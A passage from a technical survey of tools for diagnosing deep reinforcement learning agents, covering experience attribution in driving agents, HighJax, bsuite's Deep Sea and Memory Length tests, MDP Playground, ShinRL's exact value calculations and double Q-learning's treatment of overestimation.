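Bad experiences made little difference in three stages but a large difference in the full task. In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more damage than removing the whole experiences. Without its penalty, a dangerous action still earns points for progress, so the agent can learn to prefer it.

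To explain individual decisions, Irfan and colleagues looked at test drives in which FULL succeeded and one of the other versions failed. They found the last decision before the failure at which FULL would have acted differently, then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences responsible for FULL's preference. In 46 of 47 of these decisions, removing or neutralizing a small group made FULL choose the failing version's action. The median group contained one experience. Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the decision.

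In one case, FULL braked and steered left, while SKIP accelerated straight ahead and left the road. FULL's Q-value was 6.14 higher for braking left than for accelerating straight ahead. The search traced this preference to an experience in episode 435, when the agent had accelerated straight ahead in the same situation and left the road. Without the update on that experience, the Q-value for accelerating was 1.49 higher. With the update but without its penalty, the Q-value for braking left was 0.48 higher. The penalty therefore contributed 5.66 to the preference for braking left, and the rest of the experience contributed 1.97.

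This is a more definite answer than a gradient score, and a developer can look up the episode. But it is exact only for the fixed log, because an agent trained without episode 435 would have explored differently and had other experiences. Many choices in the full task were near ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, which may be why such small groups could reverse them. Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in the full-task log, and the researchers did not test whether removing as many ordinary updates would do similar damage.

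The explained situations lay on the failing version's route, and FULL rarely passed through them. When FULL took over at the explained decision in nine failing drives, it reached the goal in three. In the other six, the decision came too late to save the car. Without the experiences that explained the decision, FULL failed in all nine. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, and exact replay does not extend to neural networks. They suggest using their results as a reference for checking approximate methods.

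### HighJax

Nobody has yet combined a behaviour measure with data attribution in a deep reinforcement learning agent. To make this easier, Rachum and colleagues built HighJax, a faster version of the motorway simulator that Hu and colleagues used. The agent drives on a four-lane road with fifty other vehicles and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It earns up to 0.4 points per step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right, and loses 1 point for a collision, which ends the episode.

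Rachum and colleagues, for example, defined a collision measure from six observations, each taken two steps before a crash. The agent had moved left in two of them, moved right in two and accelerated in two. The measure is the average probability that a policy repeats the action that led to the crash. In their training run, the agent first learned to avoid crashes by driving slowly in the right-hand lane. After about 4 million steps it began to drive faster and crash more often, because the extra points for speed outweighed the losses from collisions. The researchers worked this out from the rewards, without an attribution method, so it gives a plausible answer to compare such a method's results with.

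*HighJax* is a free software package that includes a PPO trainer and Octane, a program for browsing recorded episodes. A user who notices something odd can pause at that moment, mark the actions that should count for or against the behaviour, and save the behaviour under a name. The trainer then records the score for every saved behaviour throughout the next run. The documentation gives a command for a training run similar to the published one.

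A researcher could use this to score each record's influence on the collision measure, remove the records with the highest scores, retrain, and see whether the measure falls further than after removing records at random. The simulator's speed would help because such tests need many retraining runs. Liu and colleagues' comparison took 3,200 for each robot and random seed.

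## bsuite: small tests of separate abilities

Behaviour measures and attribution scores deal with one agent or one training run. If every agent trained with an algorithm does badly, the fault may lie in the algorithm, and it is hard to find in a large environment. Osband and colleagues give the example of a developer who thinks better exploration would help on a difficult task, changes the algorithm accordingly and sees no improvement. The change may not have improved exploration, or exploration may never have been the problem. Each attempt to find out could take days and cost thousands of dollars in computing.

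They built bsuite to make such questions cheaper to answer. It contains 23 small experiments, most of which test one or two abilities. They compare it to unit tests in software, which check one function at a time, and to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers used as a simple test of image recognition before moving on to harder ones. At August 2019 prices, running DQN on the whole suite cost less than $6.

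### How an experiment works

Each bsuite experiment fixes a set of environments, the number of episodes for which an algorithm may learn in each one, and the analysis that turns the recorded results into plots and a score from 0 to 1. The environments are versions of one task, often of increasing difficulty. Many benchmarks fix only the environment, so researchers can train for different lengths of time or report different measures, which makes their results hard to compare.

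Most of the scores depend on regret, which is the shortfall in reward compared with the best possible policy. The analysis rescales the average regret so that random actions score 0 and perfect play scores 1:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{regret of the algorithm}}{\text{regret of random actions}}$$

Suppose the best policy earns 1 point per episode, random actions earn 0.2, and the algorithm averages 0.8 over all of training. The algorithm's regret is 0.2, compared with 0.8 for random actions, so it scores 0.75. The average includes the early episodes, so a slow learner scores lower than a fast one even if both end up with the same policy.

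Osband and colleagues want every experiment to meet five criteria:

- Targeted: performance reflects a key issue in reinforcement learning.
- Simple: the task leaves out anything that would confuse the result.
- Challenging: the task pushes algorithms beyond their normal range.
- Scalable: the results show how performance changes with difficulty, not only how well an algorithm does on one task.
- Fast: results arrive within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor.

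The table shows the suite by ability. Credit assignment means working out which earlier action was responsible for a reward.

| Ability | Experiments | What changes between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic learning | Choosing between levers with fixed payoffs; recognising MNIST digits; catching a falling block; cart-pole; driving an underpowered car up a hill | Only the random seed |
| Coping with noise | The same five tasks with random noise added to the rewards | Standard deviation of the noise, from 0.1 to 10 |
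| Coping with scale | The same five tasks with all rewards multiplied by a constant | The constant, from 0.01 to 100 |
| Exploration | Deep Sea; Deep Sea with random transitions and noisy rewards; swinging up a pole from a hanging position | Size of the grid; height limit for the pole |
| Credit assignment | Two "umbrella" tasks in which only the first decision matters; a task about how far ahead the agent looks | Number of steps or of distracting features |
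| Memory | Memory Length; Memory Bits | Number of steps or of bits to remember |
| Generalisation | None of its own: it uses the digits, cart-pole, the car and the pole swing-up | As above |

The environments record the results themselves, so a developer can test almost any existing program without rewriting it. The software then plots the results and produces a one-page report that researchers can add to a paper.

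### Deep Sea

Deep Sea is a grid of $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, and at each step it moves down one row and either left or right. It receives a reward of 1 only if it goes right at every step, which takes it to the bottom right corner. Each move to the right reduces the return by $0.01/N$, so the best possible return is 0.99, and going left every time gives a return of 0. The agent has two actions, but which one moves it right differs from square to square, so it cannot succeed by learning to repeat one action.

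A single move to the left puts the reward out of reach for the rest of the episode. A policy that chooses at random therefore finds it with probability $2^{-N}$, and the chance of at least one find in 10,000 episodes is

$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-N}\right)^{10{,}000}$$

For $N = 10$, one route in 1,024 is rewarding, so random play should find it about 10 times. For $N = 20$, one route in 1,048,576 is rewarding, and the chance of finding it even once is about 1%. For $N = 50$, the largest size in the suite, that chance is roughly one in 100 billion.

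An ε-greedy agent can do much worse than random play. Until it finds the reward, its only feedback is a small penalty for moving right, so it learns to go left. Suppose it prefers left everywhere and takes a random action 5% of the time, as bsuite's version of DQN does. It then goes right with probability 0.025 at each step. Random play has a one in 1,024 chance of making ten such moves in a row. For this agent the chance is $0.025^{10}$, or about one in 10 quadrillion, so longer training would not help.

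To succeed, an agent has to follow a series of moves for what it might learn at the end, which researchers call deep exploration. Bootstrapped DQN does this by training an ensemble of Q-value estimates, each on a different random sample of the agent's experience, and following one member for an entire episode. The members' estimates differ for squares that the agent has seldom visited, and if the chosen member happens to assign a high value to going right, the agent will keep going that way. In bsuite's version, each member also includes a fixed random network, which keeps the estimates from all being the same for squares that the agent has never visited.

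Osband and colleagues ran Deep Sea with DQN, bootstrapped DQN and an actor-critic agent. Only bootstrapped DQN scored well, and its learning time rose steadily with grid size, far more slowly than $2^N$. They suggest it would also work on grids larger than 50, which is plausible but goes beyond their results.

### Memory Length

In Memory Length, the agent receives a signal of +1 or −1 at the first step of an episode. At every later step the signal is 0, and the agent also receives the fraction of the episode that has passed. Its action matters only at step $N$, when it gains 1 point for choosing the action that matches the original signal and loses 1 for choosing the other. Episode lengths range from 1 to 100 steps.

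In the paper's main text, a run succeeds if its average regret is less than 75% of random play's. If the agent is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is $2p - 1$ and its regret is $2 - 2p$. Random play has a regret of 1, so the agent passes if $p$ averages more than 0.625 over the episodes. This threshold is low, but an agent with no memory cannot reach it once the signal has disappeared.

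DQN and bootstrapped DQN learned nothing for any length above 1, since their networks keep no information from one step to the next. The actor-critic agent, which had a recurrent network, did well at lengths up to 30 and was essentially random beyond that.

A limit used in training the agent explains the sharp drop. A recurrent network learns by backpropagation through time, which traces an error back through the network's earlier steps to find how its memory should have changed. To save computation, programs usually trace back only a limited number of steps. For this agent the limit was 30, so in longer episodes the error at the end could not affect how the network handled the signal at the beginning. The match between this limit and the episode length at which performance drops is strong evidence for this explanation, though raising the limit and checking whether the drop moves would be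 a more direct test.

A middling score could come from a memory that is unreliable at every length or from one that works well but only up to 30 steps, and a developer would respond differently to each. The plot of performance against length distinguishes the two cases, which the score alone cannot do.

### Comparing algorithms, optimisers and ensembles

DQN did well on the basic tasks and fairly well on credit assignment, generalisation, noise and scale, but extremely badly on exploration and memory. Bootstrapped DQN scored about the same, except that it did much better on exploration. The recurrent actor-critic was usually worse than both, but it was the only one to beat random play on memory. These results mostly confirm what researchers already knew about the three algorithms, which is a useful check on the tests, because a suite that gave DQN a high score for memory would be faulty.

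Osband and colleagues also ran DQN with different optimisers, comparing plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with RMSProp and Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight. DQN did better with RMSProp or Adam than with SGD in every category, and Adam was slightly ahead of RMSProp in most. SGD was particularly weak on generalisation and scale. They chose each optimiser's learning rate from three values, using only the basic tasks. They note that SGD may be more sensitive to the learning rate, so finer tuning might have narrowed the gap.

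"Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning" tests bootstrapped DQN with ensembles of 1, 3, 10 and 30. Larger ensembles generally did better in all categories, but 30 was not much better than 10. The effect was strongest in exploration, where ensembles smaller than 10 could not solve large Deep Sea grids and larger ones solved them reliably. Earlier experiments had also found that the benefit levels off this early, though the known mathematical guarantees do not predict it. The result suggests that an ensemble of 10 gives developers most of the benefit of 30 with a third of the computation.

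Even the large ensembles failed some versions of the pole swing-up, which counts toward the exploration score. Osband and colleagues examined the learning curves and suspected unstable training, a problem that has little to do with exploration. Double DQN, a variant that reduces overestimated Q-values, might correct it.

### From a weak score to a suspected cause

A developer would normally start with bsuite's radar plot, which shows scores for the seven abilities on the spokes of a wheel. Suppose an agent in a large game forgets which key it needs by the time it reaches a door 50 steps later, and its learning algorithm gets a middling score for memory. The plot for Memory Length might show good results up to 30 steps and random play after that. The developer would then look for a setting of about 30 and find the limit on backpropagation.

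The next step is to raise the limit to 60 and repeat Memory Length, which takes minutes instead of days. If the drop moves to about 60, the developer has found what limits the algorithm's memory in the small task. The developer still has to retest the agent in the game, because it might be forgetting the key for some other reason. If the agent had instead failed at every length above 1, the likely cause would be a network with no working memory, and changing the limit would not help.

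Osband and colleagues describe a similar case in which an algorithm fails at credit assignment beyond 20 steps. If rewards in the developer's own task arrive much later than that, poor credit assignment is a more likely cause of failure than poor exploration.

Finding the cause is harder when several scores are low, because the categories share experiments. Cart-pole counts towards basic learning, credit assignment and generalisation. Versions of it with noisy or rescaled rewards count towards two more categories, and the pole swing-up, a related task, counts towards exploration. A single difficulty with these tasks could therefore lower six of the seven scores. This may have happened in the optimiser comparison. SGD was worse in every category, but the gap was especially large on the cart-pole tasks, where Osband and colleagues suspect numerical problems. A developer should look at the individual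 experiments before concluding that an algorithm has six separate weaknesses.

### What the scores leave out

The algorithm learns from scratch in each environment, so bsuite tests many small policies but not the one the developer wants to deploy. If a driving policy brakes needlessly near cyclists, for example, bsuite can at most show that the algorithm used to train it handles delayed penalties badly.

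Two algorithms can also fail for different reasons and get the same score, because the standard analysis uses only behaviour. One might have learned the wrong Q-values, while the other has the right ones but explores too much. A developer needs the exact Q-values to tell these cases apart, and ShinRL calculates them.

Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the 2019 release of bsuite has no experiments on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to divide a long task into reusable parts. All the environments have a fixed list of actions, so algorithms that output continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, cannot use them directly.

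The paper's main text and appendix are also inconsistent on some details. For Memory Length, the main text gives 10,000 episodes and uses the share of successful runs as the score, while the appendix gives 1,000 episodes and uses rescaled regret. For Deep Sea, the main text lists grid sizes from 10 to 50, but the appendix starts at 5.

The two descriptions of the Deep Sea score differ as well. In the appendix, a run succeeds if its average regret over 10,000 episodes is below 90% of the regret of random play. In the text, the average regret has to fall below 0.9 within $2^N$ episodes. An agent that solved the 10-by-10 grid after 3,000 episodes would pass by the appendix's rule and fail by the text's, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. The choice of rule matters little from $N = 14$ upwards, where $2^N$ is more than 10,000.

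Anyone repeating an experiment can take the number of episodes from the software, but scores have also changed between versions. The changelog in Safety's *Bsuite*, a page on a site that checks software packages for security problems, lists a correction in version 0.3.0 that altered the pole swing-up scores and another in version 0.3.1 for experiments filed under the wrong ability. In an old copy of the project's home page, GitHub's *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*, Osband says that another change would affect scores and that users should run all agents with the latest code. Scores from two papers can therefore be compared safely only if both used the same version.

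### MDP Playground: changing one property at a time

When the Deep Sea grid grows from 10 to 20, the episode becomes twice as long, the number of squares rises from 100 to 400, and the reward becomes about a thousand times harder to find by chance. Any of these changes could in principle explain why an algorithm fails at 20. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides a set of test environments whose properties a developer can change separately.

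The simplest environments have eight actions and eight states, two of which end the episode. Their transitions are randomly generated and then stay fixed. The developer can delay the rewards, make them depend on a sequence of states, change how many sequences earn a reward, and add noise or irrelevant features. The agent can also receive each state as a picture of a polygon, which the program may shift, rotate, flip or resize. In other environments, the agent uses continuous actions to move an object to a target.

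In one example from Rajan and colleagues, the environment rewards sequences of three states, with a delay of one step and a reward density of 0.25. The six non-terminal states allow $6 \times 5 \times 4 = 120$ sequences without repeats, and a quarter of them, or 30, earn a reward. To act optimally, the agent must consider the last four observations and actions, three for the sequence and one for the delay. If performance falls when the developer increases only the delay, the delay is almost certainly the cause.

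The tests by Rajan and colleagues take very little computation. A DQN run of 20,000 steps took about 35 seconds on one core of a laptop, and a whole experiment on delay, with 50 runs, took about half an hour. They estimate that their tests need about a tenth of the computation that bsuite does. They consider bsuite's environments a step between their own and complex games, and say that bsuite's expert-chosen settings work well but are harder to vary.

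When they increased the share of sequences that earned a reward, the performance of one of bsuite's example agents, a DQN agent, rose in proportion, which did not happen with the other bsuite agents. They found that this agent kept the same exploration rate ε throughout training, while the others gradually reduced theirs. An agent that keeps taking random actions probably earns more from them when rewards are common, which would explain the pattern.

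### Whether results from small tasks carry over

A diagnosis made in a small environment is useful only if it also holds in the environment the developer cares about. Rajan and colleagues tested this by changing some of the same properties in Atari games and simulated robots.

Their most practical result is about the time unit, which sets how long the agent waits before choosing its next action. In the small target-reaching task, performance was best at an intermediate value. The same was true of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, even though experts had chosen its default value. Tuning the time unit in complex environments improved performance by as much as 100%. Results on the small task correctly indicated that the setting was worth tuning, but they could not give the best value for the robot, and Rajan and colleagues warn against using their small environments to choose such values.

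Delayed rewards reduced DQN's performance in the small environments and in the Atari game Q*bert. Results were noisier in complex environments because these already contain delays and other difficulties. Transforming the polygon pictures reduced DQN's performance much more than that of Rainbow (an extended version of DQN) or A3C (an actor-critic method). Both also outperform DQN in complex environments, but with only three algorithms, the match between these results could be a coincidence.

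They also found a fault that clearly did carry over. In one version of a popular software library, Rainbow did badly on the polygon pictures although the simpler DQN did well. The researchers changed Rainbow's settings one at a time and traced the problem to its noisy networks, which explore by adding random variation to the weights. The library had implemented these incorrectly, and the researchers then observed the same problem in more complex environments. A coding error is the kind of cause most likely to carry over, because the same faulty code runs in every environment.

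In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) offered evidence on a smaller step, from tables of values to neural networks. They argued mathematically that soft Q-learning, which favours actions with higher estimated values but ignores how uncertain the estimates are, should explore badly. They compared it with Thompson sampling, which follows a policy chosen at random according to its probability of being the best, and with K-learning, which adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried.

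In a version of Deep Sea small enough for tables, soft Q-learning failed on large grids and the other two succeeded. The researchers then used bsuite to test neural network versions of all three, and the learning times closely matched those from the tables. The theory's prediction therefore held for networks, though only on the same task and with a single layer of 50 units.

None of these experiments shows that a better bsuite score leads to better performance in a large task. Better exploration will make no difference in a game where the agent already explored well enough. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that soft Q-learning and related algorithms can perform extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty.

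### The project since 2019

Osband and colleagues called their first collection bsuite2019 and expected more to follow. They planned for a committee of researchers to choose new experiments each year at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The project's description still describes this review as a future event and mentions no later collection, so the plan probably lapsed.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code repository as archived, and therefore read-only, in its entry *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*. The last recorded change was on 13 April 2024, and 20 issues were still open as of the index's August 2025 check. An earlier Ecosyste.ms record shows the repository was already archived in February 2025.

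Somebody has updated the installable package since then. PyPI's *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)* lists 0.3.6 as the newest version. The uploader used Python 3.14.4, so the upload is no older than October 2025, when Python 3.14 came out. The main difference in the description is that the package has lost one of its ways of storing results. The update looks like maintenance rather than a revival of the project.

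Researchers still use Deep Sea, but often without the rest of bsuite. In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) tested a method that gives less weight to estimated rewards and more to exploration where the agent is uncertain. Most of the methods they compared could solve the ordinary version of Deep Sea. In the harder version, which has random transitions and noisy rewards, only their more exploratory variant solved the task in every run at every size.

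Ma and Lee also found that a form of Thompson sampling became much slower as the ordinary grid grew, but O'Donoghue and colleagues had found that it scaled well. The two groups started with different assumptions about the rewards, which may explain the disagreement. They also reported different measures, which bsuite's fixed analysis was meant to prevent.

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) used Deep Sea to test DP-DQN, which explores with one network instead of an ensemble. Before each episode, the network trains on a randomly weighted sample of its experience, mixed with invented experiences that have random rewards between 0 and 1. These invented rewards make unvisited squares look promising. The network then stays fixed for the whole episode. The table shows the results for $N = 20$, with ten runs of 10,000 episodes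 per method.

| Method | Runs that solved the grid | Average episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| DP-DQN | 10 of 10 | 602 |
| Bootstrapped DQN, 20 networks with random priors | Not stated | 5,210 |
| DP-DQN without the invented experiences | 0 of 10 | – |
| Ordinary DQN | 0 of 10 | – |

Ordinary DQN failed, as the calculation for random play suggested it would. DP-DQN also solved the 50-by-50 grid, in 1,925 episodes on average. The row without invented experiences is more informative than the ranking because it shows that those experiences made the difference. However, the method draws them from a complete list of the grid's squares, and a developer whose agent receives camera images would not have such a list.

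There is less evidence that researchers still use Memory Length. The *Bsuite* documentation of another software library, DI-engine, uses it as the example of a bsuite task, but recent work on memory has moved to broader collections of tests. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) lists bsuite among existing memory tests and objects that these mostly involve abstract puzzles or navigation. The paper divides one of its own collections into simple diagnostic tasks and complex tasks with images, so that researchers can check an agent's memory in a simple setting first. Its second collection has 32 tasks for a simulated robot arm.

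In one of the robot tasks, a coloured cube is visible for five steps and hidden for five more, and the robot then has to pick the cube of that colour from several. A PPO agent with a recurrent network learned to do this with three colours when it received frequent rewards for progress, but its success rate was close to zero with five or nine. When it was rewarded only for completing the task, it failed even with three colours.

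The robot has to remember the colour for far fewer steps than the 30 that bsuite's recurrent agent managed in Memory Length. The agents were different, so the comparison is loose, but the robot probably didn't fail because the delay was too long. It also had to recognise the colour in an image, distinguish it from more alternatives and control an arm. PPO solved every task when given complete information about the scene, including the answer, so the tasks are possible. But this removed the need to interpret images as well as to remember, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure was due to memory.

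## ShinRL: comparing learned values with exact ones

bsuite's scores depend only on what an agent does, and an agent can act perfectly with the wrong Q-values. Kitamura and Yonetani (2021), in *ShinRL*, illustrate the problem with MountainCar, the underpowered-car task that bsuite also includes. Suppose a developer trains a deep Q-learning agent on it and the return is high. In theory, Q-learning with a table of values should find the optimal Q-values, but nobody can tell from the return whether a neural network has found them too. Kitamura and Yonetani therefore built a software library that calculates the correct values for comparison.

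A chain of three states shows how the return can hide an error. State 1 is at the left end, state 2 is next to it, and the goal is to the right of state 2. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving right is worth 1 in state 2 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in state 1. An agent that moves left in state 1 hits the end of the chain and stays where it is. It loses one step, so the move is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the agent goes right afterwards. Suppose training produced these estimates:

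| Action in state 1 | Optimal value | Agent's estimate | Estimate minus optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 1.30 | +0.40 |
| Left | 0.81 | 1.00 | +0.19 |

Both estimates are too high, but the agent still goes right because 1.3 is more than 1.0. If it also goes right in state 2, it gets the best possible return.

The errors could still mislead someone who uses the values to explain the agent. For example, HIGHLIGHTS and VIPER weight states by the gap between the best and worst Q-values. The true gap in state 1 is 0.09 but the learned gap is 0.3, so both would give the state more than three times its correct weight.

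### Two standards of correctness

A developer can compare an agent's estimates with the optimal values, $Q_*$, or with the values of the agent's own policy, $Q_\pi$. The two are equal in the example because the policy is optimal. Suppose instead that the agent's estimates in state 1 are 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right. It goes left forever and earns nothing, so the value of going left under its policy is 0. Its estimate of 0.5 is 0.31 below the optimal value but 0.5 above what the agent will get.

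The difference between the agent's estimates and $Q_\pi$ shows how badly the agent predicts its own future return. The difference between $Q_\pi$ and $Q_*$ shows how much return its policy loses compared with an optimal policy, and only this difference affects the score.

In this section, a value gap is the learned value minus the optimal value, so a positive gap is an overestimate. Kitamura and Yonetani's code uses the same convention, but in the caption of their main plot, negative gaps are overestimates.

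### What ShinEnv calculates

ShinEnv, the part of the library that handles environments, extends the classic control tasks in OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection. It goes through every possible pair of state and action and records the reward and the probability of each next state. From these tables it can calculate four things:

- The optimal Q-values (`calc_optimal_q`).
- The Q-values of any given policy (`calc_q`).
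- The state visitation frequencies of a policy (`calc_visit`).
- The exact undiscounted return of a policy (`calc_return`).

The optimal values come from value iteration, which starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly applies the same consistency condition as Q-learning, but to every state and action at once and with the true probabilities:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

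If all values in the chain start at 0, the first round gives a value of 1 for going right in state 2. The second round gives 0.9 for going right in state 1. The third gives 0.81 for going left in either state, and the values no longer change after that. For the Q-values of a particular policy, the calculation replaces the maximum with an average over the actions the policy would take.

The visitation frequency of a state is the probability of being there at each time step, with later steps discounted:

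$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, P(S_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. An agent that starts in state 1 and always goes right has a frequency of 0.1 for state 1, 0.09 for state 2 and 0.81 for the goal, if the calculation treats the agent as staying at the goal. An agent that always goes left has a frequency of 1 for state 1 and 0 elsewhere, so a developer could see that it never collects information about state 2.

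Without these tables, a developer has to estimate returns by running episodes, and the estimates vary by chance. The exact calculations are also quick. Computing the visitation table for MountainCar took about a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

ShinRL includes a maze, cart-pole, MountainCar and a pendulum that the agent has to swing up. MountainCar and the pendulum can also give the agent images instead of numbers. The exact values remain available, so a developer can test whether learning from images makes the estimates worse.

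### Running one algorithm in four ways

Deep Q-learning differs from value iteration in two main respects. It approximates the values with a neural network, and it learns from its own experience instead of a known model. ShinRL has a separate setting for each, called approx and explore. The project's home page, OMRON SINIC X's *ShinRL*, describes the four combinations:

| | Uses the known model | Learns by exploring |
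|---|---|---|
| Values in a table | Tabular dynamic programming | Tabular reinforcement learning |
| Values from a neural network | Deep dynamic programming | Deep reinforcement learning |

If deep Q-learning produces bad values, the developer can keep the network but give the algorithm the true model. If the values are now right, the network can represent them, and the fault must involve the experience the agent collected. If they are still wrong, the network or its training causes errors even with perfect information. The developer can also replace the network with a table and keep the exploration, which tests whether the collected experience leads to bad values without the network.

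The two causes can also interact. A network might learn well from complete data but generalise badly from patchy data, while a table learns slowly but correctly from the patchy data. Both intermediate versions could then work, and only the full deep version would fail. The four runs would still show that the problem lies in the combination.

### MountainCar with and without random actions

In their first case study, Kitamura and Yonetani trained two ε-greedy deep Q-learning agents on MountainCar. One used ε = 0.1, and the other used ε = 0, so it took no random actions. Both solved the task, and their training losses were almost the same.

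The visitation tables show that the agent with ε = 0.1 could visit almost every reachable state, while the agent with ε = 0 could visit only a limited set, even after many steps. Both agents' learned values were wrong in many places, mostly too low with ε = 0 and too high with ε = 0.1. Kitamura and Yonetani do not explain why the agent without random actions underestimated. They show the errors as coloured maps without an average, so it is hard to say which agent's values were worse overall.

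It may seem odd that the losses did not reveal these errors. The loss measures the Bellman error, the difference between an estimate and its training target, which is itself partly an estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains why this is a poor substitute for the error in the values. If $\Delta$ is the amount by which an estimate differs from the true value, the Bellman error is

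$$\Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\Delta(s',a')$$

so errors in successive states can cancel. In the chain, suppose the agent's data include the step from state 1 to state 2 but not the final step to the goal. If the network's estimates for going right are 1.3 in state 1 and 1.444 in state 2, the Bellman error for the recorded step is practically 0, because 0.9 × 1.444 = 1.3. Yet both estimates are more than 40% too high. With incomplete data, a Bellman error of zero is compatible with value errors of any size, as the survey notes from a 2022 proof by Fujimoto and colleagues.

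### Overestimation and double Q-learning

Researchers had known for decades that Q-learning tends to overestimate action values. Its target uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates are +0.1 and −0.1, the estimates are right on average, but the maximum is 0.1 too high. Training then spreads this error to earlier states.

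*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that errors from any source can cause overestimation, even those of a network that fits its data perfectly but is wrong between the data points. If $m$ actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

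Overestimation does no harm if it raises all the values equally, since the ranking of the actions stays the same. In practice it differs between states and actions, so it can make a worse action look better.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt had proposed in 2010, uses two sets of estimates. One selects the best action and the other supplies its value:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_2\bigl(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\bigr)$$

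If $Q_1$ overestimates an action by chance, it will probably select that action, but $Q_2$ is not especially likely to overestimate the same one. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted this idea to DQN with a minimal change. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, called the target network, so that its targets don't change at every update. In their Double DQN, the current network selects the action and the target network evaluates it.

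"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compares the average value estimate with the discounted returns from running the trained policies, because exact values could not be calculated for Atari games. DQN's estimates were consistently too high in the six games shown, and in two of them the overestimation was extreme. Scores in those two games fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the returns and its learning was more stable, which is good evidence that overestimation had been harming DQN's policies.

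ShinRL allows a more complete check, because exact values cover every state and action, including those the agent never tries. In the MountainCar study, the diagnosis led to a repair, double Q-learning, which improved the learned values except for some state-action pairs that the agent had not visited during training. A check based on sampled returns would have missed those pairs. But the ordinary agent already solved the task, so the study does not show that the repair improved an agent's performance.

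Double DQN also only partly fixes overestimation. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Its two sets of estimates are too alike, since one is an old copy of the other. Their algorithm instead trains two sets of Q-values, each on different samples from the replay memory and with targets from the other set. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and performed better in 47.

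More accurate values did not always produce a better agent, however. When Nagarajan and colleagues used two separate networks instead of two outputs of the same one, overestimation fell much further, often to the point of underestimation. Overall performance was 23% above Double DQN's, compared with 31% for the version with a shared network. Giving each of the separate networks its own replay memory reduced the estimates further and substantially harmed performance. So although a large value gap is an error, removing it may do the agent more harm than good.

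### Noise and misleading rewards

The second case study in Kitamura and Yonetani's paper tests a theoretical prediction about value iteration when its calculations contain errors. They added random noise to every update, as a stand-in for the errors that a network or limited exploration would cause. They then compared ordinary value iteration with versions that choose the new policy by a modified rule:

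$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi \Bigl( \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q_k(s,a)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\pi) \Bigr)$$

The KL term measures how far the new policy is from the previous one, so $\tau$ sets the penalty for changing the policy. $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, and $\lambda$ sets the bonus for randomness.

The KL penalty helps because it makes the policy depend on many past estimates. Without the entropy bonus, and starting from a policy that chooses at random, the solution is

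$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j \le k} Q_j(s,a)\Bigr)$$

so errors in different rounds partly cancel. Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9, and each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single round ranks them wrongly about 41% of the time. The sum over 100 rounds ranks them wrongly less than 1% of the time, if the noise doesn't spread between states.

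In the maze, the version with a KL penalty coped with the noise and easily reached the optimum, while the entropy bonus mattered less. Kitamura and Yonetani measured this by the largest difference between $Q_\pi$ and $Q_*$, which reflects the quality of the policies rather than the accuracy of the noisy estimates. They then tested deep Q-learning on a small version of Breakout, where adding both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus raised the return. That agrees with the theory, but they report no exact values for Breakout, so the result doesn't show that the terms helped for the same reason as in the maze.

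The third study uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic algorithm with an entropy bonus. The task was to swing up a pendulum, but the researchers corrupted the reward by adding about 4.9 whenever it was −5 or lower, so a reward of −5 became roughly −0.1. This encourages the agent to leave the pendulum hanging near its starting position, although the best policy is still to swing it up.

A moderately larger entropy bonus made SAC more robust to the corrupted rewards, as a 2021 proof by Husain and colleagues had suggested. The replay memory also contained a wider range of states and actions as the bonus increased. SAC may have been more robust because its policy was more random or because it had explored more, and changing the bonus alone cannot separate these explanations.

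### Fu and colleagues' oracle tests

Before ShinRL, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) took a similar approach in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, a larger study of why deep Q-learning goes wrong. They used eight small environments with known solutions, including four mazes, MountainCar and a pendulum. They began with an algorithm that knew the environment exactly and updated every state and action, so the network was the only source of error. They then made it learn from samples, and finally from a replay memory, which brought it close to DQN.

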